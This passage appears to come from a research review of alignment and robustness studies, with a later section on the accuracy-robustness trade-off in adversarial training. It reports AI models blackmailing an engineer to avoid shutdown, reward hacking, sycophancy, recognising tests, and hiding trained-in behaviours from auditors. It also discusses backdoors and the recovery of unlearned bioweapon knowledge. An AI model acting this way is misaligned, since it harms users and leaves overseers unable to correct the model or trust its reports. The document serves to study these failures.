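| Mixing, 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| 10,000 good examples afterwards | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

Without the cue, misalignment rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. A developer who used only the standard questions could therefore miss the problem even if most of the training data was insecure code. With the cue, some misalignment remained when only 5% of the examples were insecure code. The average rate rose with the share of insecure code, but the rate for some questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, so a test with only a few questions could be misleading.

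Training on good examples afterwards worked much better than mixing, and removed nearly all of the misbehaviour with or without the cue. The 0.41% in the table, which is the rate with the cue, is about ten answers in 2,400. Dubiński and colleagues stress that this is ten times the rate without the cue, and that the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. But because so few of these answers remained in either case, the difference is weak evidence of hiding.

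### Prompts that excuse bad behaviour

The last row of the table concerns prompts that make the bad behaviour seem acceptable. The training examples still contained insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The original study of emergent misalignment found no broad misbehaviour in models trained this way. Dubiński and colleagues did find it in GPT-4.1 when a question also mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, but GPT-4o showed almost none (0.3%).

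A related method, inoculation prompting, puts the same instruction before every bad training example. An instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" accounts for the bad answer, so training is less likely to make the model behave badly in general. Developers then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that this suppresses misbehaviour on ordinary prompts. But GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with this instruction also gave misaligned answers after harmless instructions, such as one to be a direct, honest assistant. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not.

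Another experiment placed 90 questions among 3,000 ordinary training examples. The answers to the 90 questions matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, and each question asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, a model later asked a question in this format said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without an instruction, seven of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the training instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%, so inoculation had made the behaviour more likely under that instruction. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered it. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt suppressed the behaviour unless the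 test prompt was very similar to it.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples both by changing its general tendencies and by learning tendencies tied to particular cues. The remedies reduce the general change but may leave much of the cue-linked behaviour in place. When the cue appears, the misbehaviour isn't limited to the original topic, so a model with a coding cue may give harmful advice about anything. Testers who don't know what the bad examples were would have little chance of guessing the cue.

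The remedies still reduced misbehaviour overall, often eliminating it on ordinary prompts and making it less frequent when the cue was present. Inoculation also worked better with on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it generated itself. In an experiment with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the exact training instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after on-policy training and 21.6% after training on another model's answers. On-policy training also eliminated GPT-4.1's misaligned answers after harmless or opposite instructions. It helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

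Including the reasoning behind each answer also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the exact training instruction was 18.4% after training on another model's answers. It was 3.1% when the training examples included both the answers and the reasoning of a model that reasoned first, and 6.3% when the developers removed that reasoning but kept the answers. The reasoning may help because it gives a harmless explanation for each wrong answer, for example that the user wanted one.

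These experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards. They show that common remedies can leave conditional misalignment in place, but they don't measure how often it occurs in the models that companies release.

### Planted triggers and trained silence

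Researchers had earlier found that safety training can fail to remove behaviour that depends on a cue. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to act maliciously when a trigger appeared, much as a dishonest company might plant an undetectable backdoor in a classifier. Dubiński and colleagues report that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even adversarial training. Conditional misalignment is more worrying in one respect, because it arises without anyone intending it.

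In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran the experiment closest to commercial practice. They first let models learn to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored, which made the models misaligned more broadly. They then gave the models ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chats. Misbehaviour disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning worked better, reducing misalignment by 75% to 90%. The models learned on-policy and reasoned before answering, which may partly explain why inoculation prompting worked better here than in most of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

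Sometimes the cue that changes a model's behaviour is a sign that it is being tested. Williams-King and colleagues compare this with malicious software that checks for signs of an analyst's virtual machine, such as an unusually small hard drive, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's tests, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI. This was partly because the model recognised that it was being tested, so the score is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

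Training can also stop a model from admitting to a behaviour that it still has. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave language models 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. At first, the models often described their behaviour when asked. The researchers used an automated system to find prompts that produced these confessions, had another model rewrite the answers without the confessions, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. Afterwards the models confessed far less often but still showed the hidden behaviours more than the original model did.

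This adversarial training was meant to stop the model from confessing to its hidden behaviour, not to remove that behaviour, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training against harmful acts only hides them. It does show a risk of training against a warning sign. If developers penalised a model for admitting to bad intentions, it could stop admitting to them but still have them.

Sheshadri and colleagues then measured how well an AI investigator could identify each behaviour. It could make ten guesses, and a guess counted if it described the behaviour correctly. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58.0% when it had a tool that made the model continue many varied texts outside the usual chat format. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings helped in some easier cases, but not reliably. The tools that helped most with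 models trained on descriptions of their behaviour helped much less with models trained on examples of it, especially after the stronger form of training against confession. Some behaviours, such as flattery, were easy to see in ordinary answers even though the models no longer admitted to them.

### Training a model to agree with itself

If a cue makes a model misbehave, developers could train the model to respond the same way with and without the cue. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods that make a model's answers more consistent across versions of a question or repeated attempts at it. The methods use the model's own output as the target, so nobody has to write correct answers. In one method, the model answers a plain question, then learns to give the same answer when the question also contains a misleading cue.

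Africa and Mani trained open models to misbehave in several ways, then applied consistency training. This reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, in 63%. But it reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 25% of runs, and usually made it worse. In the sycophancy test, a user might ask the model to confirm that the largest number dividing both 48 and 18 is 8, when the right answer is 6.

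Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training tends to remove unstable behaviour and strengthen stable behaviour. Nearly all the sycophantic answers followed the same pattern of approval and praise, while the reward hacks varied greatly. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

A control experiment by Africa and Mani complicates this explanation. They trained each model on its own most likely answer, with no selection or revision. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and left sycophancy almost unchanged. When the model revised its answer before training on it, sycophancy rose by 7.8 percentage points. Training a model on its own output therefore seems to be enough to weaken unstable behaviour, while selecting or revising answers strengthens sycophancy. The increase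 in sycophancy was large in base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and almost absent in models that had.

Earlier researchers successfully used consistency training against sycophancy, but their models already gave good answers to plain questions. Africa and Mani's models often gave sycophantic answers to plain questions, and training then spread those answers to other versions of the question. Models with conditional misalignment behave well without the cue, so consistency training should push them toward behaving well with it too. But to do this directly, developers would need to include the cue in training, and they usually don't know what it is. Africa and Mani did not test models that deliberately deceive their developers, but they expect such deception to be stable, like sycophancy.

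### Corrections that carry over

Some corrective training does improve behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's earlier models had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that this happened mainly because nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats, while in the dilemmas the model acted as an agent with tools such as email.

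They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour in three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much training text, it fell to about 1%.

These scores overstated the improvement. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than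 Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. This training may also have helped Sonnet 4.5 recognise tests.

Training worked much better with a different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant had no tools and no dilemma of its own, yet this training reduced misbehaviour in the original tests as much as the larger set of dilemmas had, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on the separate audit. These results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

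In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. These results are good evidence that training can change a tendency across quite different situations. Hidden failures could still remain, and Kutasov and colleagues say their tests cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.

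OpenAI has had less success with documents. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained a model on texts about either aligned or misaligned AI. The misaligned texts made the model's behaviour worse in situations close to those in the texts, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chats and agents, the choice of texts made little difference. The two companies used different models and documents, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the different results.

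A model's character can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b that researchers trained to follow a written constitution. None showed gross emergent misalignment, but between 15.0% and 40.5% of their answers were misaligned in subtler ways, compared with 1.0% for the original model. Some of these answers counted as misaligned because they were politically sensitive, so the figures don't measure only dangerous behaviour.

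In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also notes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes hidden problems harder to detect from their output. The interpretability team has therefore shifted towards monitoring models' internal activity and investigating the causes of specific misbehaviour.

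### Unlearning and never learning

Developers can also prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge by filtering the relevant texts out of its training data. Unlearning methods instead try to suppress knowledge the model already has. Fine-tuning can help distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge, because the model should regain suppressed knowledge faster.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, but no worse on unrelated subjects. In ordinary tests, filtering worked about as well as circuit breaking, a method that disrupts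 a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

They then fine-tuned the models on biology papers related to the dangerous topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as the models protected after training. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when models were fine-tuned on general Wikipedia articles. Those articles could not have taught the dangerous material, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. The filtered models did not improve on the dangerous questions after the same Wikipedia training.

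In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether developers could go further by suppressing knowledge during the main stage of training. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed the 20% of the training text with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. For comparison, they applied RMU, an unlearning method, to a finished model trained only on filtered text.

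The models in the table have about one billion parameters. The middle column shows the increase in each model's loss on medical questions (higher is worse), compared with a baseline model trained on everything. The last column shows how much medical text it took for each model to match the baseline at predicting medical papers.

| Method | Increase in loss on medical questions | Medical text needed to recover (million tokens) |
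|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 2.09 |

Before fine-tuning, the model with unlearning seemed to know the least medicine. But it needed only about one and a half times as much text to recover as the model with filtering alone, while the model with suppression needed about 20 times as much. Unlearning would therefore have ranked first in a test done before fine-tuning, even though most of its effect was easy to undo. The unlearning began from a filtered model, so the experiment doesn't measure how well unlearning would work on a model that had learned medicine in full.

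Even the best result is modest, since 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion on which Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest models. But their measure may make recovery look easier than it is, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning the papers' style. After longer fine-tuning, the model with suppression still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone.

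Filtering is practical only when developers can identify the texts that teach the unwanted ability. This is easier for virology than for flattery or deception, which occur in texts on every subject. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied later. The filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

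## Must a system give up average accuracy to gain worst-case robustness?

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier less accurate on unaltered photographs. The task itself might force that loss, in which case no future method can avoid it, or the loss might come from today's models, datasets and training methods. Theorists have proved results that support each explanation. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how far the adversary may change an input (its budget), how much the classes overlap, which classifiers developers can choose from and how much data they have.

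### One strong cue and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues prove their theorem for an artificial task in which each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability. The first feature is a strong cue, which equals the input's class 95% of the time and the opposite class the other 5%. Every other feature is a weak cue that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a small number η for class +1 and on −η for class −1.

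Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its centre lies three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that outputs the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time without using the strong feature.

An adversary can now change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. For an input of class +1, it subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves their centre from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly like those of class −1, and the classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. A change of 0.06 is far too small to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

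No classifier can escape this choice. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the strong feature is right with probability p, then

robust accuracy ≤ p × δ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

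The proof depends on the inputs where the strong feature points to one class and the weak features to the other. Without an attack, these are 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right, so following the strong feature is an error. A classifier that is 99% accurate errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements. Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class, so they disagree with the strong feature on the 95% of inputs where it is right. These inputs look just like the ordinary disagreements, so the classifier still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, which gives it correct answers on at most 19% of attacked inputs. On the other 5%, every feature points to the wrong class, and a classifier that predicted the opposite class whenever all the features agreed would lose far more accuracy on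 ordinary inputs than it gained under attack.

This argument applies to every classifier, however complex, and to any amount of training data. The adversary doesn't need to know the classifier, because it makes the same change every time. But the conflict depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong and on the adversary having a budget of at least 2η.

Tsipras and colleagues also show that ordinary training does not find the robust classifier. For a standard type of linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the loss under attack gives 95% for both.

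### Errors near the boundary

The trade-off also follows from where a classifier's answers change. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust risk, which they call robust error, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the ordinary error rate. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary. The cat-and-dog classifier had a natural error of 0.02 and a boundary error of 0.90, which add up to its robust risk of 0.92.

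The equation holds for every classifier, and both parts could be zero, so it doesn't imply a trade-off by itself. To show that the two parts can conflict, Zhang and colleagues use a task in which every input is a number between 0 and 1. This range is divided into intervals that alternate between the two classes, and each interval is as wide as the largest change the adversary can make to an input.

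| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a lower robust error than the one that ignores its input. The problem is the same as with the vaccine refrigerator, because the adversary can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, where the right answer is different. If the adversary's budget were a tenth of a stripe's width, only about 20% of inputs would be close enough to an edge to be at risk.

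Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES. Minimising the number of errors directly is computationally intractable, so they use a smooth substitute φ, which is small when the number inside it is large and positive. The classifier gives each input x a score f(x), and the sign of the score is its answer. Training minimises

E[ φ( f(x) × y ) + max over x′ within the budget of φ( f(x) × f(x′) / λ ) ]

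The first term favours scores with the right sign. The second term, which doesn't contain the right answer y, favours classifiers that give the original input and its altered version scores of the same sign. This pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

A smaller λ gives robustness more weight. Suppose the right answer is +1, the classifier's score is 2, and the adversary can lower that score to −1. If the adversary could lower it only to +1, the second term would, with a common choice of φ, be about 2.9 lower when λ is 1 but only 0.29 lower when λ is 10. In the striped task, training tends towards the perfect classifier as λ grows and towards the constant one as λ shrinks to zero.

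Zhang and colleagues prove that a closely related expression is an upper bound on how far a classifier's robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error, whatever the data. They also prove that no bound of this general form can be tighter. Developers can therefore adjust λ to balance accuracy and robustness in a principled way. Whether they must give up accuracy to gain robustness still depends on the task.

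### Classes that keep their distance

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers usually alter photographs too slightly for people to notice. A person who labels the altered photographs correctly is both accurate and robust, so the task itself does not seem to require a trade-off. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical version of this argument.

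They call classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that some classifier then labels every input correctly, even after any change of size up to r. This classifier picks the class that contains the nearest possible input. If an adversary changes a cat photograph by less than r, the result is less than r from the original but more than r from every dog photograph, since the original was at least 2r from all of them. The classifier therefore still answers "cat".

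Yang and colleagues then measured the separation in four image collections, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different categories are about 54 steps apart on a scale of 0 to 255, while the usual attack changes each value by at most 8. For handwritten digits, the separation is 0.737 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with an attack of 0.1. The margin is smallest in SVHN, a collection of house numbers, where the separation is about three times the size of the attack after three faulty examples are removed from the 73,257. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. They say the task used by Tsipras and colleagues is different because its classes overlap.

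These measurements are weaker evidence than they look. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires separation between all possible photographs of different classes, but they could measure only the photographs in a collection. A sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs from different classes differ in each feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Among 50,000 examples, it is practically certain that every such pair differs by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is over 60 times the adversary's budget of 0.06. Yet Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier for this task can be both very accurate and robust on new inputs. Separation in a collection shows only that a classifier could be perfect on that collection, perhaps by memorising it.

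Tsipras and colleagues answer the more persuasive argument, the comparison with people. On some benchmarks, machine learning models are more accurate than people, possibly because the models use brittle cues that people ignore. Ignoring those cues may make people more robust but less accurate. The comparison therefore shows that a robust classifier can be as accurate as a person, but not that it can be as accurate as the most accurate model.

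### Classifiers that are too simple

A classifier that is both robust and accurate may exist outside the set that developers consider. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs a task in which every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the right answer 51% of the time. The adversary can change each feature by up to 0.5.

With 40,000 features, the total leans towards the right answer by 800 on average, with a standard deviation of 200. A classifier that adds up the features is therefore right more than 99.99% of the time without an attack, but the adversary can shift the total by 20,000. Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier can bring its robust error close to zero. A classifier can do this if it first rounds each feature to +1 or −1, because a change of 0.5 never reverses a feature's sign. Rounding restores the original features, so this classifier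 is as accurate under attack as without one.

Rounding did not help the cat-and-dog classifier, because many brightness values lay close to a rounding boundary. In Nakkiran's task, every feature starts one unit from the boundary, and the adversary can move it only half that distance.

Among classifiers that add up some chosen subset of the features, Nakkiran proves that

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

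where γ is a positive number that doesn't depend on how many features there are. As the standard error approaches zero, the robust error has to approach 1. A classifier that uses a single feature is right 51% of the time, and the adversary cannot reverse its answer. One that uses three features is right 51.5% of the time, but under attack it needs all three to be right, which happens only 13.3% of the time. A researcher who tried only these classifiers might wrongly conclude that the task forces a trade-off.

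Robustness sometimes takes much more computation than rounding. In Nakkiran's second construction, each input contains a puzzle and a faint copy of its solution. An ordinary classifier can read the solution and never make a mistake. The adversary can erase the faint copy, so a robust classifier has to solve the puzzle. Nakkiran chooses puzzles on which any algorithm does barely better than guessing unless it runs for an exponentially long time. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but it would take too long to run on a large puzzle. Such puzzles are unlikely to occur in nature, as Nakkiran notes, but a puzzle that is merely too hard for neural networks of a certain size would have the same effect on those networks.

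It is unclear how much this explains about real image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust, up to a point, which fits Nakkiran's explanation. But deep networks are flexible enough to fit training data even when the labels are random, so a shortage of suitable classifiers is unlikely to be the full explanation.

### Too few examples

Robustness can also require much more training data than accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task whose two classes form bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres.

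Suppose there are 10,000 features, and each averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use the feature values of a single training example from the first class as its weights. Each weight is then 1 plus noise, typically of size 5. The classifier is still right on more than 99.9% of new inputs, because the noise mostly cancels over the sum of 10,000 terms.

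An adversary that can change each feature by 0.5 makes the noise add up instead. It can move the classifier's score by about 20,000, twice the average score, so the classifier is wrong on practically every input. If the developers average 25 examples, the noise in each weight shrinks from 5 to 1. The adversary can then move the score by only about 5,800, and the classifier is nearly always right even under attack.

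Schmidt and colleagues prove that a cleverer method could not avoid the need for extra data. In their setting the noise increases with the number of features d, but slowly enough that one example still gives a standard error of at most 1%. Any algorithm then needs on the order of

ε² × √d

examples to be robust, apart from a logarithmic factor, where ε is the adversary's budget for each feature. With fewer examples than that, the expected robust error is about one half, no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. A task with 100 times as many features needs about 10 times as many examples for robustness, while one example remains enough for accuracy.

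The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. If every feature is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that rounds its inputs doesn't. Handwritten digits are mostly pure black and white, which may explain why researchers made faster progress on them than on colour photographs.

In Schmidt and colleagues' task, robustness requires extra data, but with enough data a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Limited data can also lower ordinary accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a task where the ideal predictor makes no errors, with or without an adversary.

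A small version has three features, a, b and c, and the right answer is always a + c. The only training example is a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, with the answer 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the smallest, 0, 0 and 1. The system therefore gives a no weight, and if a has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 1.

Adversarial training adds more examples with correct answers. Suppose it adds a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, again with the answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are ½ for a, ½ for b and 1 for c. The system now gives some weight to a, but also to b, which is irrelevant. If b averages zero, varies independently of a and has a variance of 10, the error rises to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 2.75. If b had a variance of 1 instead, the error would fall to 0.5.

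A correct example can therefore make the system worse on average. This happens because several sets of weights fit the examples, and the smallest set isn't the best for the inputs the system will receive. Enough examples would determine all three weights and remove the problem.

Unlabelled data can also help. In robust self-training, developers train an ordinary model, use it to label a large number of new inputs, and then train a robust model on all the data. In the example, b varies much more than a across the new inputs, so a weight on b would change the predictions a lot. Among the weights that fit both examples, those whose predictions stay closest to the ordinary model's are about 0.91, 0.09 and 1. They reduce the error to 0.09, well below the ordinary model's.

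Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for noise-free linear tasks with unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model, and its robust error equals its standard error. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled photographs, it recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

They also found that the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrows as the training set grows, which suggests that the gap might vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had found instead that adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when examples were few, especially for handwritten digits, and reduced it when examples were plentiful.

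Both patterns can occur in the same task as the amount of data grows. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and others proved in 2020 that in some simple tasks with a weak adversary, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing. If the adversary is strong enough to change the right answer, a gap remains no matter how much data there is.

### A small budget

When classes overlap, even the best classifier makes some errors, and a robust one may have to draw its boundary in a different place. In a made-up medical test, there are 100 healthy patients per unit of the scale near a reading of 50. The number of sick patients per unit is also 100 at 50, but it rises by 2 with each unit, from 94 at 47 to 106 at 53. The most accurate rule calls everyone above 50 sick.

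Suppose an adversary can change each reading by up to 3. The adversary can make a healthy patient look sick if the true reading is above the threshold minus 3, and a sick patient look healthy if the true reading is below the threshold plus 3. Lowering the threshold slightly from 50 exposes healthy patients with readings near 47, at a rate of 100 per unit, and protects sick patients with readings near 53, at a rate of 106 per unit. Lowering it further keeps reducing worst-case errors until the threshold reaches 47, where both rates are 100.

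The robust threshold has moved by 3, the same as the adversary's budget. With no attack, it causes 9 more errors than the old threshold among the 591 patients with readings between 47 and 50. A budget of 6 would move the threshold by 6 and cause 36 extra errors. In this example, the number of extra errors without an attack grows with the square of the budget, so a small budget adds very few.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on how far the decision boundary can move when a classifier is optimized for robustness. They compare the best classifier for unaltered inputs with the best one against an adversary who can change each input by up to ε, and place no restriction on the form of either. If the original boundary is smooth, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart. If it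 may have corners, the limit is a constant times √ε. An earlier limit by two of the same mathematicians was ε raised to the power 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of features. Leaving aside the constants, with 100 features and ε = 0.01 the earlier limit is about 0.96, compared with 0.01 for smooth boundaries and 0.1 for boundaries with corners under the new theorem.

The theorem has strict conditions. The number of inputs of each class must vary smoothly from place to place, and the balance between the classes must shift steadily with distance from the boundary. The constants depend on the data and typically grow with the number of features. A version of the theorem covers limited data, but with 10 features and ε = 0.1 it requires between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples.

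The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers any classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. The freedom to use any classifier therefore cannot explain why the conflict disappears in Morris and colleagues' own theorem.

One difference is that the strong feature takes only the values +1 and −1, which breaks the smoothness condition. More importantly, Morris and colleagues measure the distance between boundaries, not the number of errors. When a classifier combines many features, a boundary very close to the best one can still misclassify half the data. For example, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.06 in the classifier that averages the 10,000 weak features moves the boundary by only 0.06 in each feature. But inputs of class +1 have an average close to 0.03, so nearly all of them are then misclassified, and ordinary accuracy falls from 99.87%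 to about 50%.

### When a loss remains

Another result from October 2026 shows that robustness can still reduce average accuracy when the classes are overlapping bell curves and data is unlimited. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified form of the transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. The network learns each new task from labelled examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Kumano proves that if developers first train it against an adversary on many related tasks, it approaches the lowest possible robust error on new ones. But its accuracy on unaltered inputs can be lower than that of a network with ordinary training.

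The formulas for the best weights explain why. Suppose feature i has mean μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, with variance vᵢ, and the features vary independently. The best weight for ordinary accuracy is μᵢ / vᵢ, while the best weight against an adversary is

μᵢ / (vᵢ + τ)

where τ is zero without an adversary and grows with the budget.

For example, feature 1 might have a mean of ±1 and a variance of 1, and feature 2 a mean of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01. Feature 2 is more reliable because its standard deviation is half the size of its mean, while feature 1's is equal to its mean. The best ordinary classifier therefore gives feature 2 20 times the weight of feature 1 and is right 98.7% of the time. But an adversary that can make a total change of 0.5 can easily reverse the sign of feature 2, and accuracy falls to about 1%.

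Against this adversary, the best classifier gives feature 2 less than half the weight of feature 1. It is right 70.6% of the time under attack, but only 86.1% of the time without an attack. Neither more data nor a more complex classifier would improve on this accuracy under attack.

With a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the best robust classifier has an ordinary accuracy of 98.68%, compared with 98.73% for the best ordinary one. The results of Kumano and of Morris and colleagues are compatible because, in this example, robustness reduces ordinary accuracy for any fixed budget, but the loss almost disappears when the budget is small. If both features had the same variance, the two formulas would give weights in the same proportion, so robustness would not reduce ordinary accuracy.

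Kumano also finds that robust prediction needs extra examples, similar to what Schmidt and colleagues proved. To come equally close to the best possible error, ordinary prediction needs one example in the prompt, while robust prediction needs a number that grows with √d.

A more general condition for a trade-off comes from Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*. If an adversary can change a classifier's answer to some input, at least one of the two answers must be wrong. Such an input therefore adds at least one error to the ordinary count or the count under attack. For any classifier, however much data its developers had,

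standard risk + robust risk ≥ share of inputs whose answer the adversary can change

If the adversary can change the answer for 40% of inputs and the standard risk is 1%, the robust risk is at least 39%. Bahmani concludes that robustness requires giving up accuracy when no nearly optimal predictor is smooth, that is, when all of them change their output sharply near many inputs. This is true of the stripes, because every accurate classifier has to change its answer within the adversary's reach. When classes are far apart, a smooth and accurate classifier exists, so the inequality does not force a trade-off.

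Bahmani also applies the idea to predicting a number from d independent features of equal variance, and finds that robustness cannot be guaranteed once the adversary can change each feature by much more than 1/√d. This limit makes sense when the prediction depends on many features about equally. Suppose a system adds up 10,000 features with a variance of 1, each with a weight of 0.01. An adversary that changes every feature by 0.01 can move the prediction by 1, which is as much as it normally varies between inputs. But if the prediction depended on only one feature, with a weight of 1, the same adversary could move it by only 0.01. Bahmani doesn't state that the prediction must depend on many features about equally, so the limit sounds more general than it is.

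### Which assumption decides

The table shows what each result depends on and whether robustness still costs accuracy when data are unlimited.

| Result | What it depends on | Loss with unlimited data? |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | The budget can reverse the weak cues, and the strong cue is sometimes wrong | Yes, for any classifier |
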